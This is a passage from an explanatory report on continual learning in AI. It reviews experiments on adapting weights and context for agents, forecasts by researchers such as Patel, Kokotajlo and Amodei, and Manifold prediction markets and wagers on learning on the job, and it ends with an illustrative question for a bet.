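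*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) tested a version of self-distillation in which the teacher is the model as it was before the latest round of training. It was the only one of eight methods that left every score at or above its starting level after the model was trained on three unrelated skills in sequence. But it had trouble with change. When the researchers used it to train the model on facts that had changed on Wikipedia from month to month, the model's score on facts that had not changed fell from about 0.30 to 0.15.

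Methods that keep the weights frozen had similar problems and can also cause forgetting. GEPA, which repeatedly rewrites a model's instructions, learned the changed facts best, but its score on unchanged facts fell from 0.32 to 0.26. It also gained nearly 40 points on financial questions, then lost almost all of that gain when it moved on to biology.

### Nested Learning

Google's *Nested Learning* (Behrouz et al., 2025) proposes a different design, HOPE, whose memory modules update at different rates, so that some adapt quickly to new information while others retain what the model already knew. Another component learns its own update rule. When *VisionHOPE* (2026) adapted that component to images, the updates were unstable until the researchers controlled their size.

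HOPE beat standard models on several benchmarks, but it has at most 1.3 billion weights. Bing Liu, a computer scientist at the University of Illinois Chicago who wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that Nested Learning was not a breakthrough and was probably "just making the model forget a little bit less". He said that a model with human-level learning would have to gather its own training data from new experiences and work out what problem it was trying to solve. HOPE still needs people to supply prepared data.

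The same criticism applies to the other two methods because researchers chose the trivia facts and collected the expert answers, whereas Patel's editors noticed for themselves what was worth learning.

### Weight updates on workplace tasks

In *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* (November 2026), Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues tested weight updates on sequences of tasks that resemble a job. They gave Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, 22 bugs in one Python library, 21 tasks in a file-system app, 22 measurements in a simulated laboratory and 44 faulty queries for a financial database. The agent attempted each task 16 times, and they recorded its success rate before it could learn from those attempts, so any gain had to come from earlier tasks.

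Some agents kept records of earlier attempts in their context windows. Others updated a low-rank adapter, using either reinforcement learning or a form of self-distillation. Reinforcement learning favours attempts that did better than the average of the 16. In the self-distillation, the teacher is given a successful attempt or the feedback on a failed one. The table shows success rates in per cent.

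| What the agent could change | Bugs | File tasks | Measurements | Database | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| Weights, by self-distillation | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| Weights, by reinforcement learning | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Context (best method overall) | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Context and reinforcement learning | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

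In tests by Mirtaheri and colleagues, context alone raised the mean by 20.6 points and reinforcement learning alone raised it by 8.2. Adding reinforcement learning to the best context method raised the mean by only 2.2 more points, a gain that could be due to chance. But adding it raised the mean under all four context methods they tried, by up to 6.3 points. They also cite an earlier comparison in which weight updates did better than in-context learning on an adversarial instruction-following task, so the ranking may depend on the task.

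Agents with records of earlier attempts spent less time looking things up, but they also skipped checks. On the database tasks, they increasingly submitted a corrected query without running anything first. Reinforcement learning, which updates the model's weights, restored much of the checking without bringing back the unnecessary searches. When asked to split an electricity bill between roommates, an agent with only the records sent the payment requests and finished immediately, while one also trained with reinforcement learning read them back before finishing. Successes on that task rose from 10 in 16 attempts to all 16.

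Checking one's work is more like the habits Patel has in mind than remembering a fact is. But a sentence in the instructions telling the agents to check their work might have had the same effect. The agents also had an automatic grader and at least 16 attempts at every task to learn from, which is far more feedback than an editor gets.

### What companies offer

*Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, by Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues, describes memory features as already widely used and weight changes after deployment as still under research. Google lets customers fine-tune Gemini models with low-rank adaptation, but the customer has to start the training. In a reply to Patel's essay, an *AI 2027* co-author suggested that developers might reach continual learning gradually, by fine-tuning models every week and later every day, with more and more data from real work.

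Lin has since co-founded the company Engram with Dan Biderman. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Memory and Continual Learning*, she says she wants models to learn a company's private data as well as they know the capital of France. The founders imagine everyone having a model that is always training. The interview's introduction gives no evidence of how well such a model does a job.

Companies have reasons to be cautious even if the methods work. *Always-On Agents* points out that a change to the weights leaves no record of which fact it overwrote or how to restore it. If an employer withdraws a correction, an agent can cross out the note containing it, but a developer may struggle to remove it from the weights. The computer scientist Yejin Choi has warned that earlier safety tests may no longer be valid once a model keeps learning after release, according to Transformer. *Memory-Centric Continual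 Learning for AI Agents* (2026) describes weights as most suitable for stable, well-tested knowledge that an agent uses often, and external notes as better for anything that people need to inspect.

### Testing the mechanism or the job

Checking whether a system's weights change can settle a dispute about how it works, but a change is weak evidence that the system learns a job. In-place test-time training, one of the eight methods in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning*, adjusts the weights for each input and then resets them, so it carries nothing forward. It would pass a simple test for weight changes, but it did not improve over six years of company filings. The self-distilling agents that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested kept their weight changes, yet did slightly worse on average than agents that learned nothing. A prediction market that requires weight updates therefore also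 needs a separate condition about performance.

The boundary between context and weights is also becoming less clear. The model in *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (2025) compresses what it reads into its weights as it goes, so the weights hold information that would normally stay in the context window. This makes it 2.7 times as fast as a standard model on a text of 128,000 tokens.

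A behavioural test, such as measuring an agent's gain over a stateless baseline, treats all these systems alike. That suits an employer, but the test cannot show why an agent stopped improving, so it cannot show whether better notes would help or the weights would have to change.

A tester could find out by giving two copies of an agent the same months of feedback on choosing video clips. One copy would update its weights, while the other would keep its weights frozen and use the best notes an experienced editor could write. If the first copy chose better clips from new interviews, training would have captured something the notes left out. If the second did equally well, Patel's editors would have learned little that they couldn't write down.

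## Dated forecasts by researchers and commentators

In June 2025, Patel gave even odds that by 2032 an AI would learn any white-collar job, such as video editing, as easily and quickly as a person. He also gave even odds that by 2028 an AI would do a small firm's taxes as well as a competent general manager could in a week. The AI would have to find receipts on different websites, email people for missing invoices and file the form.

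The tax job is long and fiddly, but an agent could do it without learning on the job. Patel thought AI was about as good at using computers in 2025 as GPT-2 had been at language, and developers took four years to get from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He had less evidence for the 2032 date. He saw no obvious way to build continual learning into current models, but he pointed out that GPT-1 had come out only seven years earlier. Both dates are the midpoints of very wide ranges. He also expected the yearly chance of reaching AGI to fall sharply after 2030, when companies would no longer be able to quadruple their training computation every year, so if AI misses his dates, the wait could last into the 2040s.

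Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, replied under the essay with a 50% chance of the same kind of learning by the end of 2028. Zvi reprinted the reply under Kokotajlo's name. Kokotajlo mostly agreed with Patel about when AI could do the taxes. He expected that at about the same time as a "superhuman coder", an AI that outperforms the best engineers at any coding task, which he forecast for early 2028. But Patel expected human-like learning four years after the taxes, while Kokotajlo expected it later the same year.

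In *AI 2027*, continual learning develops gradually from weekly and then daily fine-tuning. A crude version exists in early 2027, and better methods replace it by mid-2027. Kokotajlo had already pushed his own median forecast back by a year when he replied to Patel.

Zvi was inclined to bet against Patel on both dates, apparently because he expected both developments sooner, but he wanted more detailed terms for the 2032 bet. Greenblatt's median forecast for when AI would transform the world was roughly 2032.

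### Different capabilities under similar names

Many of the other forecasts are about something easier or harder than what Patel described. *Prosaic Continual Learning*, a 2026 post, makes one of the least demanding, predicting that notes and long context windows will make a kind of continual learning "quite useful" over 2026 and 2027. The post's evidence includes a test with an irrelevant note about an apple, which Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 always mentioned and Claude ignored. Agents already gained from their history on the database questions and from practice at Earthborne Rangers, so this forecast has arguably come true.

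In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI labs would probably release something in 2026 that they would call continual learning. He thought it would be real progress, but that human-level continual learning might take another five to ten years. He compared this to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and developers are still improving.

Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted that continual learning would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Transformer reported the prediction in January 2026, and gu-log's *Anthropic Researcher's Bold 2026 Prediction* (2026) traces it to the podcast No Priors. "Satisfying" could mean anything from reliable notes to Patel's video editor.

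According to Taylor's *2025 in AI predictions*, Douglas had also said in 2025 that models capable of automating any white-collar job were "near guaranteed" by 2027 or 2028. Douglas's colleague Trenton Bricken told Patel that white-collar jobs should be automated within five years even if AI progress stalled, because companies could collect enough data on each task. If Bricken is right, AI could take over these jobs without learning them as people do, so Douglas's forecast isn't necessarily about learning.

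In February 2026, Patel asked Amodei when Patel would have no preference between a human editor and an AI that had each worked for him for six months. Amodei guessed one to three years, at about even odds, and put the chance within ten years at 95% to 99%. But he was forecasting the arrival of a "country of geniuses in a data center", which he expected to be able to edit videos, among much else. It would study the earlier interviews and edits, so it would not have to learn from experience as Patel's staff do. He said one obstacle was that models could not yet use a computer reliably enough. On OSWorld, which tests this skill, models' scores had risen from about 15% to between 65% and 70% in a little over a year.

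Other well-known dates are for much broader abilities. Ilya Sutskever, the head of the company Safe Superintelligence, said in 2025 that AI would learn as well as a human in five to twenty years. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, said that year that AGI "just feels like a decade to me". He thought continual learning was only "three or four or five" big papers away from a solution, but did not say how long the papers would take. People sometimes cite his AGI forecast as if it were about continual learning.

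By November 2026, much of the argument had moved on to superintelligence. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026), Patel wrote that he now expected AIs at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and plausibly in 2027. Tadepalli (2026) reports in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's organisation, gave a similar capability a 35% to 65% chance by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo then debated the economist Ege Erdil on Patel's podcast. According to Patel's *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), they disagreed about how likely an intelligence explosion (a period in which AI improves AI very quickly) was to occur before 2029 and produce AIs more competent than any human expert.

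The table is ordered roughly from the least to the most demanding capability. Where a forecaster gave a number of years, the deadline is that many years after the date of the forecast.

| Forecaster | Made | Capability | Probability | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Prosaic Continual Learning* | 2026 | Notes and long contexts become quite useful | Not stated | 2026–2027 |
| Patel | December 2025 | A laboratory releases something it calls continual learning | "Probably" | End of 2026 |
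| Douglas | By January 2026 | Continual learning solved "in a satisfying way" | Not stated | End of 2026 |
| Amodei | February 2026 | An AI editor as good as a person after six months | About 50% | February 2027 to February 2029 |
| Kokotajlo | June 2025 | Human-like learning in any white-collar job | 50% | End of 2028 |
| Patel | June 2025 | Human-like learning in any white-collar job | 50% | 2032 |
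| Patel | December 2025 | Human-level continual learning | "May" | About 2031 to 2036 |
| Sutskever | 2025 | AI that learns as well as a human | Not stated | 2030–2045 |
| Karpathy | 2025 | AGI | Not stated | About 2035 |
| AI Futures Project | November 2026 | AI that matches top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 35–65% | End of 2027 |
| Kokotajlo | November 2026 | AIs more competent than any human expert | Over 50% | End of 2028 |
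| Erdil | November 2026 | AIs more competent than any human expert | About 20% | End of 2028 |
| Patel | November 2026 | AIs at least as good as the best experts in every field | Not stated | 2030 |

Some of the most demanding capabilities have the earliest forecast dates, mainly because those forecasts are newer. Those forecasts also imply that easier capabilities will arrive by the same dates. An AI that matched the best video editors would have to learn a client's taste at least as well as they do, so anyone who expects such an AI by 2030 should also expect Patel's editor by then. Patel's November forecast therefore implies a date earlier than 2032 for the job, though perhaps not for learning it the way a person does.

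*Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis on what's still needed*, a discussion from December 2025, suggests forecasting continual learning and other missing abilities separately instead of asking only about AGI. It criticizes Hassabis for expecting AGI within a few years even though he named several unsolved research problems and seemed unsure that his list was complete. Separate forecasts would show which of these problems he thought would take longest.

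### Why laboratories train skills one by one

In December 2025, Patel argued that the laboratories' spending was evidence against early dates. The laboratories were paying a supply chain of companies to build practice environments in which models learn to use a web browser or make a financial model in Excel. He reasoned that this training would be pointless if models could soon learn such things on the job, and that AGI was not close if they couldn't, since people don't have to rehearse every program they might use.

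Patel quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared laboratories' practice of paying specialists for worked examples to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote down specialists' reasoning as rules. Millidge took the need for so many examples as a sign that models still lacked the core of learning. Patel saw the same problem in robotics. People can learn to operate today's robots by remote control with very little training, yet developers go into a thousand homes to collect examples of picking up dishes.

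One counterargument is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than having every copy of a model learn it separately for every customer. Patel agreed about common tools such as browsers, but thought most jobs depend on skills specific to one company.

Two months later, Patel put the puzzle to Amodei, who said Anthropic's aim was to train on enough different tasks that the model would generalise to new ones, not to teach it every skill. He had seen this happen with text. GPT-1 learned from a narrow collection, mostly fan fiction as he remembered it, and did poorly on other kinds of writing. GPT-2 learned from a broad sample of the internet and could do things nobody had trained it for. When Amodei gave a model a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect doing a rough linear regression.

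On this view, building hundreds of practice environments is a way to produce a good learner. Patel's argument also assumes that a company's spending shows what it confidently expects. But a company that saw a 50% chance of a human-like learner within two years would still want a model that could use Excel for its current customers. However, Amodei did not explain why some companies build environments for particular products such as Slack, saying he could speak only for his own company.

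### Whether AI will speed up AI research

In his essay, Patel also responded to people who expected laboratories to train a superhuman AI researcher first and let it work out how to learn from experience. He found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would solve a problem that had occupied people for most of a century. Kokotajlo's 2028 date depends on roughly the sequence Patel doubted. Greenblatt had also guessed, in his reply to the June essay, that AI research would probably be fully automated before AI matched the sample efficiency of the best human learners.

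Patel's two original dates show how much depends on this. They leave four years between the taxes and human-like learning. If AI makes research r times as fast, and w of those years are waiting time that nobody can shorten, then

years needed = w + (4 − w) / r

Kokotajlo's forecast of "later that same year" requires r to be at least 4, assuming no waiting time. In February 2026, Amodei estimated that coding models were speeding up progress by 15% to 20%, compared with about 5% six months before. The top of that range gives r = 1.2, which shortens the four years to about 3.3. By November, Patel expected automated research to fit as much progress into one year as there had been between GPT-3 and GPT-6, which came out about six years apart. That gives r = 6, which shortens the four years to eight months.

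A researcher has to wait six months to find out whether an agent still satisfies a real employer after six months. If such trials took a year in all, the estimate at r = 6 would be 1.5 years instead of eight months. Amodei made the same general point by citing Amdahl's law, the rule that the parts of a process nobody can speed up eventually limit how fast the whole can go.

Patel changed his mind in the autumn of 2026. Earlier that year he would have said superintelligence was at least most of a decade away. He then watched AI advance quickly in mathematics, where answers are easy to check, and concluded that much of AI research is checkable too. He also cited the evaluation organisation METR, which had spent three months inside Anthropic studying how much AI was accelerating the company's work. *Quickly, There's No Time* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes many people reconsidering their dates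 after METR's report. Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark had reached a similar view by May. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), he calls it a "reluctant view" that AI research will be automated from end to end.

Tadepalli disputes how much the METR report proves. He largely endorsed its findings at first, but came to think that more computing power for experiments was a likely cause of the acceleration. He also points out that faster AI research is not evidence that the resulting AI will be good at everything else, because other skills may require data from outside the field. Learning a job is a plausible example, since a laboratory can't find out from coding experiments what a particular employer thinks of a video.

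In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel answers that learning methods are general. Researchers invented the transformer, the design behind today's language models, for translation, and it turned out to work for images and much else. He thinks automated researchers could measure their progress by how fast an AI masters a video game it has never seen. He also helped fund a study of training data and model designs from 2019 to 2026, which found that better data explained more of the progress than better designs. The data improved mainly through filtering text and generating synthetic examples, which machine-learning researchers can do without knowing any other field.

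The argument about general methods is good because an AI that learned quickly enough wouldn't need an employer's data in advance. The data study is less relevant, because filtering public text is very different from interpreting an employer's complaints. Performance at video games may also be a poor guide to performance at jobs. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% on the unfamiliar games of ARC-AGI-3 when it could keep its earlier reasoning, but Patel says in the same episode that GPT-6 "can't be my video editor".

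In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence*, Lambert (2026) expects models to be superhuman at engineering large computing systems within a few years. He thinks this would make experiments much easier but would not make models "dramatically different in nature". He has also argued that continued scaling will produce something indistinguishable from human learning, so his forecast doesn't commit him to a late date for learning on the job.

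### Forecasts due by the end of 2026

Douglas forecast that continual learning would be solved in 2026, which ends in a few weeks. By the standard of Patel's video editor, this had not happened by 24 November, when Patel made his remark about GPT-6. By a looser standard, Douglas could point to Claude Opus 5.5, which achieved five more objectives in Earthborne Rangers after practice. Amodei, who runs the company Douglas works for, was more cautious. He said in August 2025 that there was some evidence the problem was easier than it seemed, and in February 2026 he saw a "good chance" of solving it within a year or two, or by early 2028 at the latest.

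Douglas and Bricken also told Patel in 2025 that by the end of 2026 a user could tell an AI to "go do my taxes". The AI would go through the user's email, purchases and work messages, ask about doubtful expenses and submit the form. This forecast is far easier to judge than one that relies on the word "satisfying", because an accountant could check the return.

Patel's forecast for 2026 requires only that a lab release something it calls continual learning, and that the release count as progress. A memory feature might qualify. In August, Patel still described continual learning as not yet working, and imagined a model that updates every day from millions of sessions.

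In 2025, a forecaster using the name Testingthewaters predicted that within six months a small model would constantly update its weights and perform about as well as GPT-4. Taylor marked this false. Most of the forecasts about 2025 that she checked were too optimistic about AI, though people who publish bold short-term predictions are not a representative group. Some were only slightly wrong. One person gave a 60% chance that an OpenAI reasoning model would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025, and AI solved one the following year.

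*AI 2027* forecasts crude weekly fine-tuning in early 2027, and Amodei's range for the video editor starts in February 2027. Patel reports that Kokotajlo expects superintelligence that year. Erdil's median forecast for full automation is 2040, but he expects that in 2027 AIs will be able to beat any video game on Steam, an online store with a very large catalogue. Testers could check this with games released after the model's training ended.

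## Prediction markets and wagers

Patel's and Kokotajlo's forecasts for human-like learning differ by about four years, and people sometimes settle such disagreements with a bet. The closest thing to a public bet on learning on the job is a few small markets on Manifold, a website where people buy YES or NO shares in questions about the future. Each share pays out one unit if its answer proves right, so a YES share price of 0.57 implies a probability of 57%. Anyone who thinks the true chance is higher has a reason to buy, which raises the price.

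Two of the markets are about changes to a model's weights after release: Manifold's *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2028?* and *Will a top-10 LMArena model have weight-based online learning by 2027?* LMArena is a website that ranks models by users' votes. *Will there by a major breakthrough in LLM continual learning before 2027?* is broader. *What will happen in 2026 related to AI?* lets traders bet on many separate events, including "a significant advance in continual learning".

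| Event | Date of price | Probability | Traders | Total traded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight-based learning before 2028 | 6 December 2025 | 38% | 3 | Ṁ315 |
| Weight-based learning before 2028 | 14 December 2025 | 36% | 3 | Ṁ365 |
| Weight-based learning before 2028 | 9 May 2026 | 57% | 12 | Ṁ18,000 |
| Weight-based learning by 2027 | 25 March 2026 | 25% | 3 | Ṁ500 |
| Major breakthrough before 2027 | 16 September 2025 | 37% | 12 | Ṁ1,065 |
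| Major breakthrough before 2027 | 29 October 2025 | 40% | 12 | Ṁ1,258 |
| Significant advance in 2026 | 16 June 2026 | Below 74% | 248 across all events | Ṁ62,000 across all events |

The last probability is only an upper limit. Manifold lists the most likely events first, and this one was not among those at 74% or above, or among those at 67% or above in Manifold's April list. All these prices predate GPT-6 Astra and the gains from practice that Epoch AI reported in October, so traders may think differently now.

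### Play money and few traders

The Ṁ stands for mana, Manifold's play money. A new user gets Ṁ1,000 free, about three times the total traded on the 2028 market by 6 December 2025. A single new user could therefore have moved that market's price a long way.

By May the market had 12 traders, but a single trader could still strongly affect the price. One had offered to bet Ṁ10,000 on NO at 50%, more than half of the Ṁ18,000 traded in total. While that offer stood, the price could not rise above 50%, because anyone buying YES would take the offer first. The price did reach 57%, so either buyers must have used up the offer or its owner must have withdrawn it.

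Prediction markets are more accurate when they have more bettors, according to Asterisk's *Are prediction markets good for anything* (2026), citing theory and practice. Some markets on AI are larger than others, and the technology news site The Information reported that bets on one new OpenAI model had reached nearly $10 million. It also reported that the odds of OpenAI announcing AGI the following year were 11% to 15% on the real-money sites Kalshi and Polymarket. An announcement is easy to check, but a company can announce AGI without having built it.

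Metaculus, a site that collects probability estimates instead of running a market, appears to have no question on continual learning. In December 2025, its question on when AGI will arrive had an estimate of May 2033. *Predictive performance on Metaculus vs Manifold Markets* compared the two sites' accuracy on questions that a person had copied from Metaculus to Manifold. That person chose the questions by personal preference, so the comparison is a poor guide to small technical markets like these.

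### Tightening the terms on weight updates

A market's resolution criteria define what counts as the event happening. Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday* gives the example of a market on whether Iran's supreme leader would be out of power. Its terms included his being "prevented from fulfilling his duties", which could conceivably cover an interruption of half an hour.

In December 2025, Manifold's 2028 market required that a model rank in LMArena's top ten while offering the ability to learn, that the public could use this ability, and that the model store new information in its weights rather than its context window.

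In January 2026 Samuel Knoche, who had created the market, noticed that on a generous reading the answer was already YES. Google let customers train a low-rank adapter for its Gemini 2.5 models, which could count as a leading model with weights that changed between sessions. Knoche didn't think it should count but wasn't sure where to draw the line. He asked the traders about a harder case, in which Gemini let users train a new adapter every day on their recent conversations.

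One trader replied that "online learning" suggests something that happens automatically in the background, as opposed to a fine-tuning service. Knoche then added two conditions:

- The weights must update automatically during or after a user's sessions. Training that somebody starts by hand doesn't count, and neither does a slower schedule such as weekly fine-tuning.
- The learning must accumulate. A system that trains a fresh adapter each time and throws away the previous one doesn't count.

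If the user had to start the training and each adapter began from the same original model, the daily Gemini adapter would fail both requirements. After another trader pointed out that nobody could try a customer's adapted Gemini on LMArena, Knoche also relaxed one condition, so the version that learns no longer has to be the one that earned the ranking. If LMArena closes, the market will use an obvious successor or, if there is none, be cancelled.

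The price rose from 36% in mid-December to 57% in May, although tighter terms should lower it if nothing else changes. New models, new traders and the relaxed condition could all have contributed, but the market has too few traders for the increase to mean much.

The terms are now clear about the mechanism but set no standard for what the model must learn. A chatbot could qualify by adjusting its weights after each conversation to remember only its users' names, even if it got no better at any job. The top-ten ranking doesn't prevent this, because the ordinary version of the model can earn it. Outsiders would also struggle to check the mechanism in a commercial model, since hidden notes can produce the same behaviour as changed weights, so traders would probably have to rely on the developer's description.

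Conversely, this market could resolve NO even if an agent learned a job very well. Zvi predicted in February 2026 that skills and context would mostly solve continual learning, but a solution of that kind would not count toward YES.

The 2027 companion has a simpler fault, which is that its title and conditions give different deadlines. The title gives 2027 and trading ends on 31 December 2026, but the conditions, apparently copied from the other market, give "before January 1, 2028". If a suitable model came out in June 2027, the market would resolve NO by its title and YES by its conditions. If the conditions are taken literally, the two markets are the same bet and should have the same price.

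### Markets without a threshold

The "significant advance" option in the 2026 market has the opposite fault. It covers what a model can do, whatever the mechanism, but sets no standard for how well the model must do it. The market's creator, mr_mino, explained that the model should remember facts and skills over a long period "like a human" and avoid the egregious memory errors that agents regularly made in the AI Village, a public experiment in which AI agents work together on shared projects.

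A trader then brought up a benchmark that measures reward, gain and cost, a description that fits Continual Learning Bench. Another trader didn't see how this would help. Higher rewards and gains and lower costs were obviously better, the trader wrote, but how high or low did they have to be? As of 16 June, the market's terms still didn't specify this. The same market also let traders bet on a clearer criterion, whether a model would score at least 80% on FrontierMath, a mathematics benchmark, according to a particular leaderboard.

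mr_mino will use personal judgment where the terms are ambiguous, and plans to settle the whole market around 1 January 2027. In an earlier decision, on whether GPT-4o would remain free, mr_mino at first insisted that free users still had it, then discovered that the account in question was a paid one and settled on NO. Traders could correct that mistake because there was a fact to check. It would be much harder for them to prove whether a model remembers like a human.

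The breakthrough market has more detailed terms, but they depend on similar judgments. The advance must make language models in general better at learning from their context, be conceptual rather than a result of scaling, be used in publicly accessible models, and be "widely accepted as legitimate". Claude Opus 5.5, which gained five objectives from practice at Earthborne Rangers, is a good test of these terms. The market lists learning from mistakes during agentic tasks as an example of suitable evidence. But an outsider can't tell whether Anthropic had a new idea or just trained a better model, and the terms don't specify who decides what is widely accepted. The same model would not help settle the 2028 market unless its weights had changed.

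Manifold's *Will there be a significant advancement in frontier AI model architecture* was similarly unclear, and one trader asked whether continual learning would count. The market stood at 27% with 20 traders in April 2026.

Small differences in wording can change a forecast substantially. *Perspectives on continual learning* surveyed AI safety researchers on the chance of widespread continual-learning agents within three years. One respondent answered 40%, but would have said about 65% if working prototypes had been enough. Another thought the survey's definition was too loose to support a prediction, and two comments contained the objection that it seemed to require changes to the weights. Answers to each forecasting question spanned 70 percentage points, and some of that spread may come from respondents interpreting the question differently.

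### Wagers between named people

There seems to be no public wager between named people on whether AI will learn on the job, though the likely parties have discussed one. Zvi was inclined to bet against Patel's dates but wanted more detailed terms for the one about learning. Kokotajlo gives a 50% chance that AI will learn on the job by the end of 2028. If Patel's chance for that date were 25% (an invented figure, since he gave only his 2032 midpoint), he and Kokotajlo would both expect to profit from a bet priced at 35%. They would still need to agree on how to decide who had won.

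People have made bets on other questions about AI, and the nearest recent example is *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), agreed in public on 15 and 16 August. William MacAskill, Samuel Albanie and Tom Cohen staked $60,000 that US real GDP per person would grow by at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. Benjamin Moll and Andrew Ho staked $240,000 that it would not. The first side breaks even on average if the chance of such growth is 60,000 / 300,000, or 20%. The bettors measure growth from the previous peak, so a rebound after a deep recession doesn't count. The bet is still open, but its result would be weak evidence about learning on the job, because many other things affect growth.

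In *Our bet on whether the AI market will crash*, Remmelt and Marcus put $5,000 against $25,000 on a crash by the end of 2026. They admit that a crash is hard to define, so they settled on revenue thresholds for three companies, at least two of which must fall short. OpenAI's threshold is $1.6 billion in 2025 or 2026. Revenue may not capture what people mean by a crash, but an accountant can check whether the companies met the thresholds.

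In an older wager, Barnett and Besiroglu offered in *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines* to bet that AI would progress slowly, and two people accepted. Barnett and Besiroglu would lose if more than one achievement on a list happened by the end of 2025. The list included benchmark results and a robot that could unload a dishwasher without breaking anything. Barnett conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu that December. Under Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, one of the bettors had written that Barnett and Besiroglu would probably lose unless something weird happened, such as people no longer publishing results on the benchmarks.

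### An illustrative question

The following question is an example that nobody is trading on. Will an AI agent learn from repeated work and become at least as good at it as experienced people by 31 December 2028? The question resolves YES if a single agent meets all the conditions by that date.

1. **Test.** The agent works through all six sequences of Continual Learning Bench, in the version released in June 2026, five times.
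2. **Control.** The same agent also does every task five times as a stateless baseline.
3. **Threshold.** Its normalized gain averages at least 50% and is at least 20% on all but one sequence. A sequence drops out for any agent whose baseline is above 80% of the maximum score, and an agent needs at least four remaining sequences to qualify.
4. **Human comparison.** Ten paid data analysts who have never seen the database answer its 40 questions under the same rules. On questions 21 to 40, the agent's average total is at least as high as the median analyst's.
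5. **Eligibility.** The public can buy the agent. It may learn through weights, notes or context, but nobody may give it advice about these sequences.
6. **Judge.** Both sides name a judge in advance. If no agent has qualified by 1 October 2028, the judge pays for a test of the three models that then lead the Epoch Capabilities Index, each in its developer's own agent.
7. **Changed or discontinued test.** The judge keeps a copy of the June 2026 version and ignores later changes. If no agent has qualified and the copy no longer runs, or the leading model has fewer than four sequences left, the bet is void and everyone gets their stake back.

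Because this market names a specific test, traders can't argue that any impressive demonstration counts, as they could in the breakthrough market. But the test is much shorter than a job, so a YES resolution would not mean that the AI video editor Patel describes exists.

If there were no control, a very able model could win without learning anything. The control also limits the effect of training a model on the benchmark, because that would raise the score both with and without memory and would tend to shrink the gain. Five baseline runs guard against luck better than the single runs in the original experiments.

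The threshold is a specific number, which the 2026 market lacked. The required average of 50% is about twice the best result published in June 2026. The separate 20% minimum prevents a high score on one easy sequence from making up for low scores on the others, as sales forecasting did for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Sequences with high baselines are dropped because normalized gain becomes unreliable near the maximum score.

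The question needs a human comparison because a 50% gain might be more or less than a person would achieve. Analysts can't be tested with their memories erased, so this condition compares scores after experience instead of gains. Using the last 20 questions also tests whether the agent copes with the database migration, which the published totals don't show. At 12 minutes per question and the $30 an hour that Epoch AI paid its players, ten analysts would cost $2,400, which is affordable for a bet the size of the one on growth.

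Allowing any mechanism avoids the dispute over weights, and requiring a product on sale rules out laboratory demonstrations. The ban on advice matters because people can do the learning for an agent, as the expert who wrote the strategy guide for Earthborne Rangers did.

The judge must commission a test because otherwise nobody may run one, a possibility that Barnett and Besiroglu's bettor raised. It is a real risk here, since the benchmark's leaderboard has no newer models. Keeping the June version protects both sides from rule changes during the bet, such as Epoch AI's ban on the overpowered card. If the test has broken or become too easy to measure learning, a refund is fairer than resolving the bet NO, because that result wouldn't reflect whether agents can learn.
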